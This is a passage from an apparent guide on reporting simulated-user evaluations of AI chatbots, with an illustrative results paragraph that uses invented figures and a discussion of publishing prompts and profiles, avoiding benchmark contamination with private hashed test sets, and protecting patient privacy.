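An adequate version, with invented figures, might read:

> In October 2026, version 3.2 of the chatbot had 10,000 conversations with simulated users. No patients took part. One language model played every user, with 50 conversations for each of 200 profiles written by two pharmacists. Each conversation ended when the user was satisfied or gave up, or after 12 messages. The chatbot gave dangerous advice about medicines in 300 conversations (3.0%, 95% interval 1.7% to 4.3%). The rate was 5.4% for users who couldn't name their medicines and 0.6% for those who could. With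 a different model playing the users, the overall rate was 4.1%. Pharmacists read 300 of the conversations and found that the simulated user had invented or changed a medical fact in six. The model that graded the replies caught 46 of 50 dangerous ones the pharmacists had planted. These results show that the chatbot can give dangerous advice, especially to users who can't name their medicines. How often it will do so with patients is unknown, because nobody has compared these simulated users with them. The appendix gives the models' names and versions, all the prompts and the grading criteria.

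The interval assumes a within-profile correlation of 0.3, which means the 10,000 conversations provide about as much information as 640 independent ones. If the vendor had treated all 10,000 as independent, the interval would have been 2.7% to 3.3%, which is much too narrow.

The longer version won't fit in a brochure, but a one-line version can still be honest: "Tested in 10,000 simulated conversations based on 200 profiles, not yet tested with patients."

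### How much to publish

Outsiders can check most of these items only if the developer publishes the prompts, profiles and transcripts. Shawon and colleagues released their simulated conversations and code. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* is more open. It comes with its scenarios, personas, prompts and simulated dialogues, as well as the real dialogues used for comparison.

Publishing a test allows developers to train their agents on it, either deliberately or by collecting it along with the rest of the web. Seshadri and colleagues tried to avoid this problem when sorting their tasks by difficulty. They used GPT-4o because OpenAI had released it a month before τ-bench appeared. Anyone testing a new model on an old benchmark can't take this precaution.

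A better solution is to write two sets of profiles by the same method, publish one and keep the other private. If the agent does much better on the public set, it has probably been fitted to those profiles. But a private set requires trust, since a vendor could fill it with easy cases or quietly drop the ones that went badly. An outside reviewer should read the private profiles. Before testing, the vendor can also publish a cryptographic hash of the file containing them, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file. After a year or so, the vendor can publish the private set and write a new one.

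Patient privacy is a separate reason to hold material back. All of Us requires individual records to stay inside a secure system, so Shawon and colleagues could share the simulated patients but not the records they were based on. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) doesn't republish the real conversations it uses from WildChat, even though that dataset is already public and has personal information removed. The researchers plan to release the conversations' identifiers instead, along with the labels, simulated messages, prompts and code. Other researchers lose little, because they can use the identifiers to look up the originals.

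A hospital's own chat records have no public copy, so readers couldn't use identifiers to look them up. The hospital could instead publish summary figures, such as the length of patients' messages and the share of patients who can't name their medicines, and let an outside reviewer see the records under a confidentiality agreement.

Invented profiles also need checking before publication. An unusual combination of age, illness and surgery can identify someone even without a name, and a simulator that was shown real messages as examples may repeat parts of them. A program can search the transcripts for long matches with the real messages, but a person should review the rare combinations.

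Neither risk justifies withholding the simulator's name and version, its general instructions, the stopping rule, the error rates or the number of profiles. None of these identifies a patient, and they give a developer little to train on.
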